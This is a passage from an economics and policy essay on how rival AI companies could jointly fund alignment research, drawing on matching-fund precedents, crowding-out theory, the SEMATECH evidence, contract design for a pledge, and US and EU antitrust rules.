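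Rotary kept its matching commitment to the Gates Foundation. According to the Global Polio Eradication Initiative's *Rotary clubs worldwide meet US$200 million fundraising challenge*, the foundation raised its grant to $355m in 2009 and Rotary agreed to raise $200m by June 2012. According to a Rotary fact sheet, the clubs reached the target early, and the foundation recognised this with another $50m that Rotary did not have to match.

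Rotary reports that since 2013 the Gates Foundation has added $2 for every dollar from Rotary, at first on up to $35m a year. That ceiling rose to $50m in 2017, according to Rotary's *World Pledges More Than $1 Billion to End Polio*. The two renewed the arrangement in 2025, and The Star's *Rotary and Gates Foundation renew partnership to eradicate polio* (2025) gives Rotary's goal as $50m a year.

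So Rotary's goal equals the largest amount the foundation had agreed to match eight years earlier, although inflation had made $50m worth less. Rotary may have come to treat the ceiling as its target, just as donors to the Global Fund might have treated two-thirds as their share. Nobody knows how much Rotary would have raised without the match. Its members had been collecting money for polio since 1985, long before the foundation became involved, and they had no rivals who would benefit from their gifts. The same offer of $2 per dollar would attract companies A and B, but not C or D.

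The Global Fund sets a similar challenge for the governments that receive its grants. KFF's *The U.S. & The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria* explains that the Fund withholds at least 15% of a country's allocation until the government commits to spend more on health than it did before. A government offered $100m would get up to $85m regardless and the rest only after making that commitment. Because the increase is measured from past spending, a government can't claim credit for money it already spends, as it could under a simple match. But a government with a growing economy would probably spend more on health anyway, and any government can move money from another health programme to meet the condition.

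Friends of the Global Fight reports that 52 disease programmes in 38 countries have stopped relying on the Global Fund since 2002. Countries also lose eligibility as they become richer, so this doesn't show that the 15% condition worked.

### Rivals who paid without conditions

In April 2014, security researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL that let attackers read passwords and other secrets from a server's memory. Much of the internet used OpenSSL, which is free software, to encrypt data. Technology companies had relied on it for years while its developers received about $2,000 a year in donations, according to the Linux Foundation's *Newly formed Core Infrastructure Initiative is the industry’s collective response*. Economists would predict this kind of free riding on a public good.

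Within weeks of the Heartbleed bug's disclosure, Jim Zemlin, head of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports shared software, phoned large companies and asked each for at least $100,000 a year for three years. At least 12 agreed, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Facebook and IBM. Time's *Google, Amazon, Microsoft Plan $3.6M for Open Source Projects After Heartbleed Bug* puts the total at $3.6m. Zemlin told eWeek that every company he called wanted to help.

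No company made its contribution conditional on a rival's, and there was no provision point. Equal shares of $100,000 left nothing to bargain over, and even the smallest of these companies could have paid the whole $3.6m, so none needed a refund. Heartbleed had also just shown them the damage neglect could do. Zemlin said he was inspired by the motto "Never let a good crisis go to waste". The companies might not have answered his calls so readily a month earlier.

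The initiative paid for full-time work on OpenSSL and supported other neglected projects. In 2020 the Linux Foundation merged it into the new Open Source Security Foundation, whose members included Google, Microsoft and IBM. In 2021 the members committed more than $10m a year. In May 2022, after a summit in Washington, the foundation published a plan that would cost about $150m over two years. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and three other companies pledged about $30m towards it.

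The $30m was a fifth of the plan's $150m cost, and the companies had no agreement to pay the rest on condition that the others did too. The plan had ten separate streams of work, so the $30m was useful by itself. A binding target of $150m might have brought in more, or it might have lost the $30m.

In March 2026 the Linux Foundation announced $12.5m in new grants for open-source security from a group that included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Some of these companies had also paid into the two safety research funds, and in both cases the sums were small for them. The 12 years since Heartbleed suggest that rivals will pay for a public good without conditions when a recent scare has affected them all and the amount is small, but they include no example of rivals paying $100m in this way.

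### Deadlines, trustees and money held back

A published target with a date gave Rotary's clubs something to work towards, and the Paris threshold let each government see how close the agreement was to taking effect. The Global Fund also announced a target, $18bn for 2026–2028, but had raised only $12.65bn by March 2026. The deadline may matter as much as the amount. The Global Fund collected pledges over many months in that round, and its board paper, *Update on Resource Mobilization and the Eighth Replenishment* (2026), concludes that this works only with a clear endpoint, because donors otherwise put off their decisions.

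In each case where money changed hands, an organisation that wasn't competing with the donors held it. The World Bank is the trustee of the Global Fund's money. The Linux Foundation held the companies' contributions after Heartbleed, and Trusted Reviews' *Facebook, Microsoft and Google aim to prevent next Heartbleed bug* reports that the member companies decided where the money went. Each contributor got a seat on the steering committee, and non-payers didn't. Reserving seats for contributors would reduce free riding, but in AI safety it would also let AI companies steer research away from questions that embarrass them.

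Funders find it harder to hold money back when the cause is urgent. The US managed to do so in 2004 partly because Congress could carry the withheld money over, and Tobias could have spent it on his own AIDS programme. An AI company could similarly spend an unmatched contribution on its own safety research, but a charity whose only purpose is to fund shared safety research has no such alternative.

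None of these cases can show how much a condition added to giving. The charities that tested matching on households sent different letters to randomly chosen groups, but there is only one Global Fund, and the US limit has covered every round since 2004. One useful comparison would be between years when the limit held down the US contribution and years when the US gave less than the limit allowed. In the latter years, an extra dollar from another donor unlocked no US money, so donors who respond to the match should have given less. Even that comparison would be hard to interpret, because the limit holds down the US contribution only when other donors give little compared with what the US has offered.

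## Would a joint fund add money or only move it?

Companies that pay into a joint fund may cut their own safety research, as company A did when it dropped its $30m plan. If a company that spends $30m a year on published safety research pledges $30m to the fund, then cuts its own programme by $20m, only $10m of the pledge is new money for safety research.

| | Before the fund | After |
|---|---|---|
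| Own published research | $30m | $10m |
| Payment to the fund | nothing | $30m |
| Total | $30m | $40m |

The fund reports raising $30m, but only $10m of that is additional, because the company cut $20m from its own budget. Economists call this crowding out, and nobody could detect it from the fund's accounts.

It also matters which research the company cut. If the $20m had paid for safety work that the company kept secret, shared safety research would have grown by the full $30m, even though the company's total safety spending rose by only $10m.

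A company can also fund safety research by diverting resources from its other work. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026) models an AI company that divides its computing power between safety research, customers, and capability research, which makes its models more powerful. Taking compute from capability research delays new models, which gives safety knowledge time to catch up but leaves customers with worse services later. Taking it from customers does not delay new models. In Gan's baseline case, where full-speed development has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, moving customers' compute to safety research early on cuts the chance to 51%. Gan assumes that this compute adds to existing safety research, but a company paying into a joint fund could more easily take the money from its existing safety budget.

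### When the offset is complete

In theory, a company might cut its own spending on alignment research by as much as it pays into a joint fund. In *The Private Provision of a Public Good Is Independent of the Distribution of Income*, Warr (1983) considered people who divide their income between their own consumption and a public good. Each cares about the total spent on the public good, not about who pays, and takes the others' gifts as fixed. Warr proved that moving income from one contributor to another leaves the total unchanged, however much their tastes differ.

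Rome and Greece, the two countries in the matching example, each have $100m, put equal weight on the public good and their other spending, and give $33m.

| Rome's income | Greece's income | Rome gives | Greece gives | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100m | $100m | $33m | $33m | $67m |
| $120m | $80m | $53m | $13m | $67m |
| $140m | $60m | $70m | nothing | $70m |

Each country gives until the amount it keeps equals the total spent on the public good. In the first two rows, both countries keep $67m, so Rome gives all of its extra $20m to the public good and Greece gives $20m less.

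Warr's proof applies the same reasoning to contributors with any tastes. The amount each contributor keeps depends only on prices and the total spent on the public good. Contributors' total income equals the amount they keep plus the amount spent on the public good. Only total income appears in this equation, so its division among contributors can't affect the result.

The transfer in the third row doesn't meet one of Warr's conditions. Greece lost $40m but had been giving only $33m, so it couldn't offset the whole loss by giving less. In 1986, Theodore Bergstrom, Lawrence Blume and Hal Varian extended Warr's result in *On the Private Provision of Public Goods*, showing that larger transfers like this one can change both who contributes and how much of the good they fund.

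The same reasoning applies to a compulsory payment. If a government takes $20m from each country and spends the $40m on the public good, each country cuts its gift from $33m to $13m, so the total stays at $67m. A binding pledge to a joint fund would have the same effect on a company that saw the fund's research as interchangeable with its own. The company with the $30m programme would cut all of it, so its pledge would add no money.

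Outside money adds slightly more. If a foundation gives $30m, Rome and Greece each cut their gifts by $10m, so the total rises by $10m. With four such countries, the same $30m would raise the total by only $6m.

### Why companies would probably offset only part

Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, explain that the result fails if a transfer involves people who give nothing or turns a contributor into a non-contributor. An AI company that publishes no safety research has nothing to cut, so its whole payment is additional. A company that publishes $10m of research and pledges $30m can cut at most $10m, so at least $20m is additional. A fund would therefore probably add the most money by signing up the companies that now publish the least safety research.

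Warr's proof also covers only one public good, while safety research consists of many different projects. No company would start the $100m programme alone, so none has an identical project to cut, though any of them could still cut related work.

*Voluntary Contributions to a Public Good* shows that the result also fails when contributors take into account their own effect on prices. AI companies compete for the same small group of researchers, so they would notice if a large fund pushed up salaries. Some of the fund's money would then pay for higher salaries instead of more research, even if none of that money would otherwise have gone to alignment.

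Andreoni's *An Experimental Test of the Public-Goods Crowding-Out Hypothesis* tested in the laboratory how a tax that funds a public good affects voluntary gifts to it. Theory predicted that people would cut their gifts by the full amount of the tax, but they cut them by less. Andreoni took this as evidence that people get some private benefit from giving. A company might similarly value the goodwill from a public contribution, which its unpublicised research budget doesn't bring.

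Another laboratory study, *Income Redistribution and Public Good Provision*, moved income between members of a group. Total group giving stayed the same, as Warr predicted, but individuals tended to adjust their gifts by less than the theory implies.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed. *Does Government Funding Change Behavior?*, a review of government funding, reports that most older studies found no measurable crowding out, while newer ones with better data and methods do find it. But *Crowding Out and Crowding In of Private Donations and Government Grants*, which uses the tax returns of non-profit organisations, found that government grants attracted private donations, possibly because donors took a grant as a sign of quality.

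The most worrying result for a joint fund comes from a dissertation by Harwell (2016). In the laboratory, a successful campaign raised more for its own charity, but the entire increase came at the expense of other charities. A sponsor that looked only at the campaign's total would not have seen the loss to the others.

Setting a standard contribution can also lead the most generous donors to give less. In *Do private incentives crowd out public good donations?* (2025), researchers rewarded people for donating up to a fixed amount. Those who had been giving more than that amount cut their donations by 13%. If a fund paid a bonus on the first $10m of each pledge, a company that had planned to give $20m might decide that $10m is enough.

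### What chip makers did with their own research

In 1987, 14 American chip makers worried about Japanese competition set up something close to a joint research fund. Their consortium, SEMATECH, aimed to improve chip manufacturing. Each member paid 1% of its semiconductor sales, with a minimum of $1m and a maximum of $15m a year. The federal government paid up to $100m a year, about half the budget. Members could still do as much research of their own as they liked.

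*High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) considers two ways SEMATECH could change its members' research spending. Under the "commitment" hypothesis, membership obliges companies to pay for research that also helps their rivals, so their total research spending rises. Under the "sharing" hypothesis, members stop duplicating each other's work, so their total research spending falls.

Irwin and Klenow used the accounts of 71 companies from 1970 to 1993, including six of the 14 members. The simple averages don't suggest a fall:

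| Research spending as a share of sales | Before 1988 | From 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| SEMATECH members | 10.5% | 11.4% |
| Other companies | 7.4% | 11.3% |

Members spent more on research after they joined, but other companies' spending rose much faster. Irwin and Klenow estimated that membership lowered research spending by 1.0 to 1.8 percentage points of sales, after allowing for each company's usual level of research, its spending in the previous year, its age and industry-wide changes. At 1.4 points, the members in their sample would have spent about $2.5bn in 1991 without SEMATECH. They spent $2.2bn, including what they paid into the consortium, so it reduced their spending by roughly $300m a year.

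They also asked all 14 members directly, but only five replied. Three said that SEMATECH had not changed their total research spending, which means that their dues came out of an existing research budget. The other two said that it had let them spend less.

### Why a fall can be good news

Irwin and Klenow interpret the fall in spending as efficient. In their view, companies were learning the same things for less money because one experiment could serve all 14 members.

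The saving on each experiment could be small. If the members were all the same size and each paid 1% of its sales, the government's match would give SEMATECH a budget equal to 28% of one member's sales. If each dollar SEMATECH spent saved a member about nine cents of its own research, that member could cut its own programme by 2.4% of sales. After paying its 1% dues, it would spend 1.4% of sales less in total, which matches the estimate.

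AI companies could make similar savings. For example, if four companies each spend $10m a year on private tests of the same method for monitoring AI agents, they could replace these with one joint set of tests that costs $10m and publish the results. Their combined safety spending would fall by $30m, but shared safety research would rise from nothing to $10m. The companies might want to keep two sets of tests, because a second team can catch the first team's mistakes.

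The SEMATECH estimate is weaker than it looks. Flamm and Wang reran the analysis on the same data in *SEMATECH Revisited* and found that the 1996 paper had swapped two sets of results. One estimated fall of about one percentage point should have been about a hundredth of a point. Another estimate, which gave more weight to larger companies, still showed a fall of about 1.5 points. Flamm and Wang also noted that 12 of the 71 companies weren't directly involved in making semiconductors. They added 46 companies and five more years of data, but the margins of error grew. They concluded that SEMATECH seemed to have reduced its members' research spending "somewhat", but that their analysis could not establish why.

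They also showed that sharing can raise spending when joint research makes a company's own projects more worthwhile. For example, two AI companies might each need $30m of basic tests before they can do a $20m study of their own model, and each study is worth $45m to the company that does it. Alone, each would have to spend $50m, more than the study is worth, so neither starts. If they split the basic tests, each pays $35m and both go ahead, and their combined spending rises from nothing to $70m.

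Flamm and Wang's survey of the theory finds that a joint research venture produces the most useful research when its members agree on how much to fund, and the least when each decides alone how much to give. A pledge among AI companies with agreed shares would be closer to the first arrangement, while an open collection would resemble the second.

SEMATECH's choice of projects probably made it easier for member companies to substitute its research for their own. *Models for an Ultraviolet-C Research and Development Consortium*, a later review, reports that about 80% of SEMATECH's research money went to projects meant to produce usable results within one to three years. Companies are most likely to fund that kind of work themselves. A fund for alignment research with no immediate commercial use would probably replace less of companies' own spending.

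After the federal subsidy ended in 1996, the remaining members paid more than they had before. They evidently thought the consortium was worth the money, even if it had let them spend less elsewhere.

### A funder waiting behind the pledge

Companies may also pledge less if they expect someone else to step in. *Crowding Out in Public Goods with a Provision Point Technology* (2015) reports a laboratory test of this. Some groups played an all-or-nothing game with full refunds. In others, if the group missed its target, the government provided the good anyway and paid for it with compulsory taxes. This backup reduced voluntary contributions. Economists call this moral hazard: people take less care to avoid a bad outcome when something protects them from it.

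The example of the four companies shows why this happens even when they pay the taxes themselves. They have agreed to pledge $40m, $30m, $20m and $10m towards the $100m programme. The table gives each company's gain if the pledge succeeds, and its gain if the pledge fails and somebody else provides the programme.

| Company | Pledge succeeds | Pledge fails, government taxes each company $25m | Pledge fails, foundation pays |
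|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10m | $25m | $50m |
| B | $10m | $15m | $40m |
| C | $10m | $5m | $30m |
| D | $10m | loses $5m | $20m |

If the government would step in to fund the work after a failed pledge, A and B prefer that the pledge fail, because they would pay less under an equal tax than they pledged. Either of them can make it fail by withholding its money. If a foundation would step in instead, all four prefer that the pledge fail.

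A foundation is therefore a more damaging backup than the government in the experiment, because it would ask the companies for nothing. This is a realistic risk, since Coefficient Giving has already committed up to $160m to Resolution without a company's help. A foundation could announce that it won't step in, but if it thinks the research is urgent, the companies have reason to doubt the announcement.

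Substitution can also happen in the opposite direction. A foundation that sees companies paying for alignment research might move its own grants elsewhere. Estimates from the study of non-profit tax returns suggested that private donations displaced some government grants, but the result was not statistically significant.

### What AI companies spend on safety themselves

To measure crowding out, we would need to know what each company already spends on safety research. Companies publish very little about this, and most of the figures are for computing power rather than money.

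| Company | Figure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | Promised its Superalignment team 20% of the compute it then had | What the team actually received |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Safety work used about 6% of its AI research compute in one week | How much of the work it published, and what it cost |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | New safety monitoring adds about 20% to compute | Research that other companies can use |

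The 2023 promise is the best-known attempt to reserve resources for safety, and OpenAI did not keep it. Half a dozen people familiar with the Superalignment team told Fortune (2024) that the team never got the promised 20% and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year after making the promise.

Even if OpenAI had kept its promise to reserve 20% of the compute it had in 2023, that amount would have become a smaller share of its total as the company grew. If its compute had grown fivefold, the reserved amount would have been 4% of the new total. A company can likewise keep a promise to spend $30m a year on published research while that sum becomes a shrinking share of its budget.

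Anthropic's figure comes from its own analysis in September 2026. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how much of their research AI carries out, how well people oversee AI agents, and how they divide their compute. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* gives the safety share for July 13–20. That week could be unusual, and the figure leaves out researchers' salaries, which may be a large part of the cost of safety work.

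A small share can still be a lot of money. If a company used $10bn of research compute a year, 6% of it would be $600m. Cutting $20m from that to help pay for a pledge would lower it by about 3%, which outsiders would be unlikely to notice.

The figure in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) covers monitoring, which makes OpenAI's own systems safer but doesn't give rivals a new method unless OpenAI publishes one. If a fund let companies count this kind of spending as a contribution, OpenAI could meet a large target without paying for any shared safety research.

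### The missing baseline

Nobody can observe what a company would have spent without the fund. Suppose a company spent $30m on published safety research in 2026. In 2027 it spends another $30m on its own research and pays $30m into a new fund. The whole payment looks like new money. But if the company would otherwise have raised its own spending to $50m in 2027, the fund added only $10m.

In an industry that grows as fast as AI, it would be hard to tell whether a joint fund had added money. Irwin and Klenow could compare SEMATECH's members with 65 other companies, and even then the answer depended heavily on the statistical method. There are only a few leading AI companies, and a successful fund would sign up most of them. Any that stayed out would be a poor comparison, because they could use the fund's published results and might cut their own research too.

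Better disclosure would help with part of this. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company record all the compute it uses, who used it and for what, and publish an audited breakdown. They want to check whether companies have slowed capability research, but the same records could show whether a company cut its safety work after joining a fund.

Dean and Larsen think that strong auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat. That would be accurate enough to detect capability research falling from 66% of compute to 20%, as in their example. It would be much less useful for detecting a small cut in a safety programme that uses only a few per cent of compute.

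Companies would also have some freedom to decide what counts as safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, think the boundary of capabilities work is too fuzzy to define perfectly and expect companies to relabel their work if it helps them. They would rather count harmless work as capability research than miss work that speeds up AI. A fund would need a similar rule for doubtful cases, and could count only research that the company has published.

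Outsiders could count published safety papers, as Strauss and colleagues did, to check whether a company published less after joining a fund. But papers vary enormously in cost, and AI is making research cheaper, so a company could publish as many papers as before while spending less.

The most useful disclosure would be each company's spending on published safety research over several years, in dollars and in compute, with money for outside researchers listed separately. Companies could then compare their spending before and after joining a fund, though they would still have to estimate how much it would have grown anyway. They would need to publish the earlier figures before anyone proposed a fund, because afterwards each company would have a reason to understate its past spending.

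## What terms would a pledge among rival AI companies need?

Even with honest figures on past spending, a sponsor would have to write a contract that rival companies would sign and keep. Contract terms can address some of the obstacles, but not others, such as a company's private estimate of what the research is worth.

### A target the companies can believe in

A pool of grants has no natural target, but the sponsor can create a real threshold by raising money for things that come in a fixed size. The sponsor might split the $100m programme into three tranches.

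| Tranche | Cost | What 90% of the money would buy |
|---|---|---|
| A secure centre for testing unreleased models | $40m | A building that can't open |
| Computing time to train one large experimental model | $35m | A smaller model, or an unfinished one |
| Five years' pay for a team of 25 | $25m | A team of 22 or 23 |

The four companies could check the first two targets against a builder's quote and a cloud company's price. The third target, for salaries, has no natural minimum, but the sponsor could attach it to the target for computing time, because a training run is useless without people to design it and study the result.

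The sponsor should also collect the tranches one at a time, as Bagnoli and Lipman proposed, and cancel the later ones if an early one fails.

Work such as mathematics has no funding threshold, because one researcher can make progress on a small grant and two can usually make more. A contract can't create one, so a matching rule suits this work better.

### When the research also helps rivals

The programme's $140m value to the four companies excludes the effects of competition between them. Published research also makes rivals' models safer, so a company may lose customers. Suppose each company loses the same amount this way.

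| Loss to each company | Total value | Gain after paying $100m | Largest workable bonus pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $140m | $40m | $40m |
| $5m | $120m | $20m | $20m |
| $10m | $100m | Nothing | None |

At a loss of $10m each, the programme is worth exactly what it costs. It could go ahead only if every company paid the full amount the research was worth to it, so none would gain by joining. A refund bonus can't change this, because the bonus pool can't safely exceed the companies' combined gain, which is zero.

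The losses would be unequal. A company known for reliable models has the most to lose when its rivals catch up, and it may also care most about safety.

The contract can exclude work that makes models more capable or easier to sell, and fund only subjects where a rival's improvement does a company little harm, such as preventing a disaster that would hurt the whole industry. Early access to the results would give companies that pay an advantage over those that stay out, but not over each other, because they would all get the results on the same day.

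Outside money is the other answer. If the sponsor pays $30m towards the programme, the companies need to find only $70m for research that is still worth $100m to them together. Their joint gain of $30m leaves room for a bonus again. If each company lost $15m to its rivals, the programme would be worth only $80m to them, and the sponsor would have to pay more than $20m before any deal was possible.

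### Values that nobody will admit

To set the shares and the bonus, the sponsor needs to know roughly what the research is worth to each company. If it asks, the companies will probably give low figures. If those figures add up to $90m, less than the programme costs, the sponsor can't tell whether rivalry has really reduced the programme's value that far or the companies are understating it.

Basing each company's share on something visible, such as sales, would help. The chip consortium SEMATECH set its dues this way, so no member could lower its bill by claiming to care less about the research. If sales gave the four AI companies shares of $45m, $25m, $20m and $10m, each would pay less than the programme was originally worth to it. But a formula can also set a company's share too high. If the four had equal sales, each would owe $25m, and D would refuse because the research is worth only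 $20m to it.

A company can also refuse a fair share and claim that it is too high, and no contract term shows whether the claim is true. If companies understate how much they value a programme, the sponsor will offer too small a bonus. This is safer than offering too large a bonus, but the sponsor may also drop the programme even if it is worth doing.

### A sponsor that has to walk away

A foundation sponsoring the pledge out of concern for AI safety will be tempted to cover a small shortfall, so the contract should not leave that decision to the foundation. A trustee independent of the sponsor would count the companies' deposits at the deadline, with no power to lower the target or extend the date. Money from the sponsor would not count towards the companies' total.

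The sponsor also needs to commit its money to another use if the companies fall short of the target. The companies may doubt that a foundation that funds only AI safety would send the money to malaria treatment, for example. Safety work that the companies want less, such as independent audits of their models or legal research on a compulsory levy, might be a more convincing alternative. The sponsor would then lose little by keeping its word, and the companies would have one more reason to reach the target.

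But the contract can bind only the sponsor's deposit. It can't stop the sponsor from finding new money a year later, or another funder from stepping in. Companies that expect such a rescue may let the pledge fail. A sponsor that plans to run several rounds has more to lose by giving in, which reduces this risk a little.

### What the bonus would cost

Suppose the sponsor offers a 20% bonus on early pledges, the rate that did best in the Purdue experiments. If the companies pledge $80m early but no more pledges follow and the fund misses its target, the sponsor owes them $16m. A charity's trustees might find it hard to defend paying that to some of the world's richest start-ups and technology companies when the research won't happen. The same $16m in grants would pay for about 27 projects of the average size that the Alignment Project funds.

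The sponsor pays the bonus only when the pledge fails, so the comparison is fairer if it accounts for that. This table assumes every failed attempt draws $80m of early pledges and uses success rates from two of the laboratory studies.

| If the bonus works as well as it did for | Success without it | Success with it | Average bonus paid | Average extra research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Purdue students | 44% | 67% | $5.3m | $23m |
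| Li, Liu and Swallow's fourth unit | 1% | 13% | $13.9m | $12m |

In the first row, each dollar of bonus brings in more than four dollars of research. In the second, the sponsor would do slightly better by making grants instead. The second row matches the programme's ratio of value to cost, but it understates what a bonus could do for a single programme. The true return on a bonus is probably between the two, but nobody knows where.

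Both rows also assume that all the companies' money is new. If the companies paid for half of their pledges by cutting their own published research, as the evidence on substitution suggests they might, the figures in the last column would halve and the bonus would clearly lose in the second case.

A sponsor could also put the $16m into the programme itself, which would cut the companies' bill to $84m and raise their combined gain from $40m to $56m. A bonus wouldn't raise that gain. If the main obstacle is that the research isn't worth enough to the companies, only the contribution helps. The bonus is more useful if the obstacle is that each company doubts the others.

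### Escrow, chips and people

Each company should deposit its money with the trustee, who returns it with interest if the target is missed. A signed promise isn't enough for a programme that runs for years, as became clear when the United States paid the Global Fund late. For a five-year programme, a company might deposit the first two years' money and provide a bank guarantee for the rest, under which the bank pays if the company doesn't.

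If the trustee also keeps every pledge sealed until the deadline, rivals don't have to discuss their research budgets.

AI companies would often rather give computing time than cash, so the contract has to set a price for it. Suppose company A pledges $36m of computing time at its list price but spends only $18m to supply it. A has then spent half of what it pledged, while the other three companies have paid their pledges in full. The programme may also end up with more computing time than it can use and no money for salaries.

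A simple rule is to count any gift at what the programme would otherwise have paid for it. If the programme could have rented the same chips elsewhere for $20m, then A has given $20m, whatever A's list price. Similarly, if a company lends a researcher it pays $1m a year, but the programme would have hired somebody suitable for $300,000, the loan counts as $300,000. Under this rule, computing time the programme doesn't need counts as nothing.

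The contract should state which chips the company will supply and when, because otherwise it could offer them at quiet times and take them back when customers are waiting. Staff on loan from a company will expect to return to it and may avoid annoying it, so they should at least work full-time for the programme's own director.

### Who chooses the projects

A company that pays $30m will want a say in how the programme spends it. But a seat on a steering committee, like those contributors got after the Heartbleed bug, would let the company direct money away from research that would embarrass it.

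The Alignment Project is a better model, since OpenAI funds it but doesn't select its projects. The companies could agree on a written scope before they pledge, and an independent panel would then make the decisions. The companies could point out factual errors before publication but not block a paper. A separate reviewer could hold back details that would help someone build a weapon.

The companies could still exclude awkward questions from the programme's scope. If the sponsor pays a fifth of the bill, it could reserve the right to choose a fifth of the projects. But companies with less control will probably value the programme less, so each such safeguard makes the funding target a little harder to reach.

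### What US antitrust law allows

Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, in the United States mainly through Section 1 of the Sherman Act. Courts treat agreements such as price fixing as illegal in themselves ("per se") and judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm (Felstead 2026, *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*).

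Joint research has had its own U.S. law since 1984. The current version, the *National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993*, requires courts to apply the rule of reason to joint research ventures. Such ventures can include theoretical analysis, experiments, prototype testing and the exchange of research results. Felstead thinks a well-drafted collaboration on AI safety could qualify, and lists pooled computing among the forms of cooperation that could improve safety.

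The companies can get further protection by notifying the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) of the venture's members and aims within 90 days of signing. If they later lose a lawsuit, they would owe the actual harm plus interest and legal costs, instead of three times the harm. The government publishes the members' names and a general description of the venture, so the pledge couldn't stay secret. The companies would also have to report any later change in membership.

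Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026), whose authors advised on a bill to change the law, argues that this route rarely suits AI safety work. Researchers who find a dangerous flaw need to call their counterparts at other companies the same day, without a formal contract, but getting an advance opinion from the agencies often takes months. These are good objections for sharing warnings, but they matter much less for a pledge, which is a formal contract with a deadline months away.

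The Act doesn't make all joint research legal. A court would still consider the effect on competition in research itself. If the four companies closed their own safety teams after founding the programme, a plaintiff could argue that they had agreed to stop competing on safety.

### A clause on each company's own research

Requiring each company to maintain its own research spending would address that argument and stop companies from funding their pledges by cutting research they already publish. For example, the contract could require each company to spend at least its average over the past two years.

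The US Act seems to leave a minimum-spending promise unprotected. Its definition of a joint venture excludes agreements to "restrict or require" a member's participation in other research, unless the members need the restriction to protect confidential information. A minimum-spending clause appears to be such a requirement. It wouldn't necessarily be illegal, but the companies would lose the Act's guarantee of rule-of-reason review and its limit on damages for that part of the deal.

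Each company could make the promise separately to the sponsor, but four matching promises to one sponsor might still look like an agreement among the four. It would be safer for each company to publish audited yearly figures for its own open safety research, which the sponsor could use to decide whether to invite it to the next round. This is weaker than a binding minimum, and neither approach would show how much a growing company would have spent anyway.

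### The European rules

European Union law bans agreements that restrict competition but exempts some categories, including research agreements that meet certain conditions. The exemption covers work that companies jointly hand to an outside organisation, so a fund run by independent researchers could qualify. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2023/1066* (2023) requires every party to have full access to the final results as soon as they are available, which open publication would satisfy. The parties may contribute unequally, as the four companies would.

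The exemption covers competitors only if their combined market share is at most 25% when they sign, as Taylor Wessing's *New block exemption regulation for research and development agreements* (2023) explains. The leading AI companies together probably exceed that limit. Basic research might escape it, because the European Commission does not apply the limit to research that isn't closely related to a specific product or technology. A theory of how AI systems form goals might count as basic research, but a method for making today's chatbots more honest probably wouldn't.

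If the companies' combined market share is above 25%, a research agreement isn't presumed illegal under EU rules, but it needs its own assessment. The companies would have to show that it promotes technical progress, that consumers get a fair share of the benefit, that the restrictions are indispensable, and that enough competition survives. A pledge to publish everything and restrict nobody's products has a good case on all four points. The rules run until June 2035, longer than most research programmes last.

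### The fight over an exemption in 2026

In December 2024 the US antitrust agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, and on February 23, 2026 they opened an inquiry into replacing them, according to the American Action Forum, a think tank. In July Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks proposed a narrow antitrust exemption for work on AI security risks.

The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would allow companies to exchange information and "assistance" to deal with six kinds of risk, including a substantial loss of people's ability to oversee or shut down an AI system, which is a central concern of alignment research. Assistance includes hardware, data, staff and "other resources", which probably covers money, although the bill doesn't mention it.

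The exemption would still suit a research fund poorly. The companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and exclusively to reduce the listed risks, with at most an insubstantial part of the work serving other purposes. Some alignment research also makes models more useful, so a company could fail that test. The bill also doesn't protect exchanges of price or cost information, which is another reason to let a trustee handle the budgets.

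*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. By mid-September, any AI legislation had only a slim chance of passing before the end of the year, according to *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026).

By then the debate had shifted to slowing AI development. On September 12 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to coordinate on the pace of development, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed. Within a week, four subscribers to AI services sued the companies. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports their claim that an agreed slowdown would make paid subscriptions worth less. The subscribers don't object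 to a company deciding on its own to slow down.

The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, also doubted the sincerity of companies that want both more safety regulation and an antitrust exemption, according to the legal news service Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. In October the Trump administration called the exemption bid "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep out competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

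A research pledge is legally much safer than an agreed slowdown, provided it doesn't cover when companies release models or how fast they develop them. Many specialists think existing law is adequate. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but thought that guidance or a quick official opinion on a specific proposal would help. The lawyer Evan Miller, according to a summary of his *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company didn't need to wait for an exemption, as Huamani and Chan (2026) report in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*.

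One expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce survey said that, under the Supreme Court's decision in *National Society of Professional Engineers*, courts may not be allowed to weigh safety benefits against harm to competition. Companies would therefore do better to defend a pledge by arguing that joint research produces more knowledge for the same money. The Mercatus Center at George Mason University makes that case for AI research ventures, because a single company can't capture the full value of basic discoveries and many inputs are costly to duplicate.

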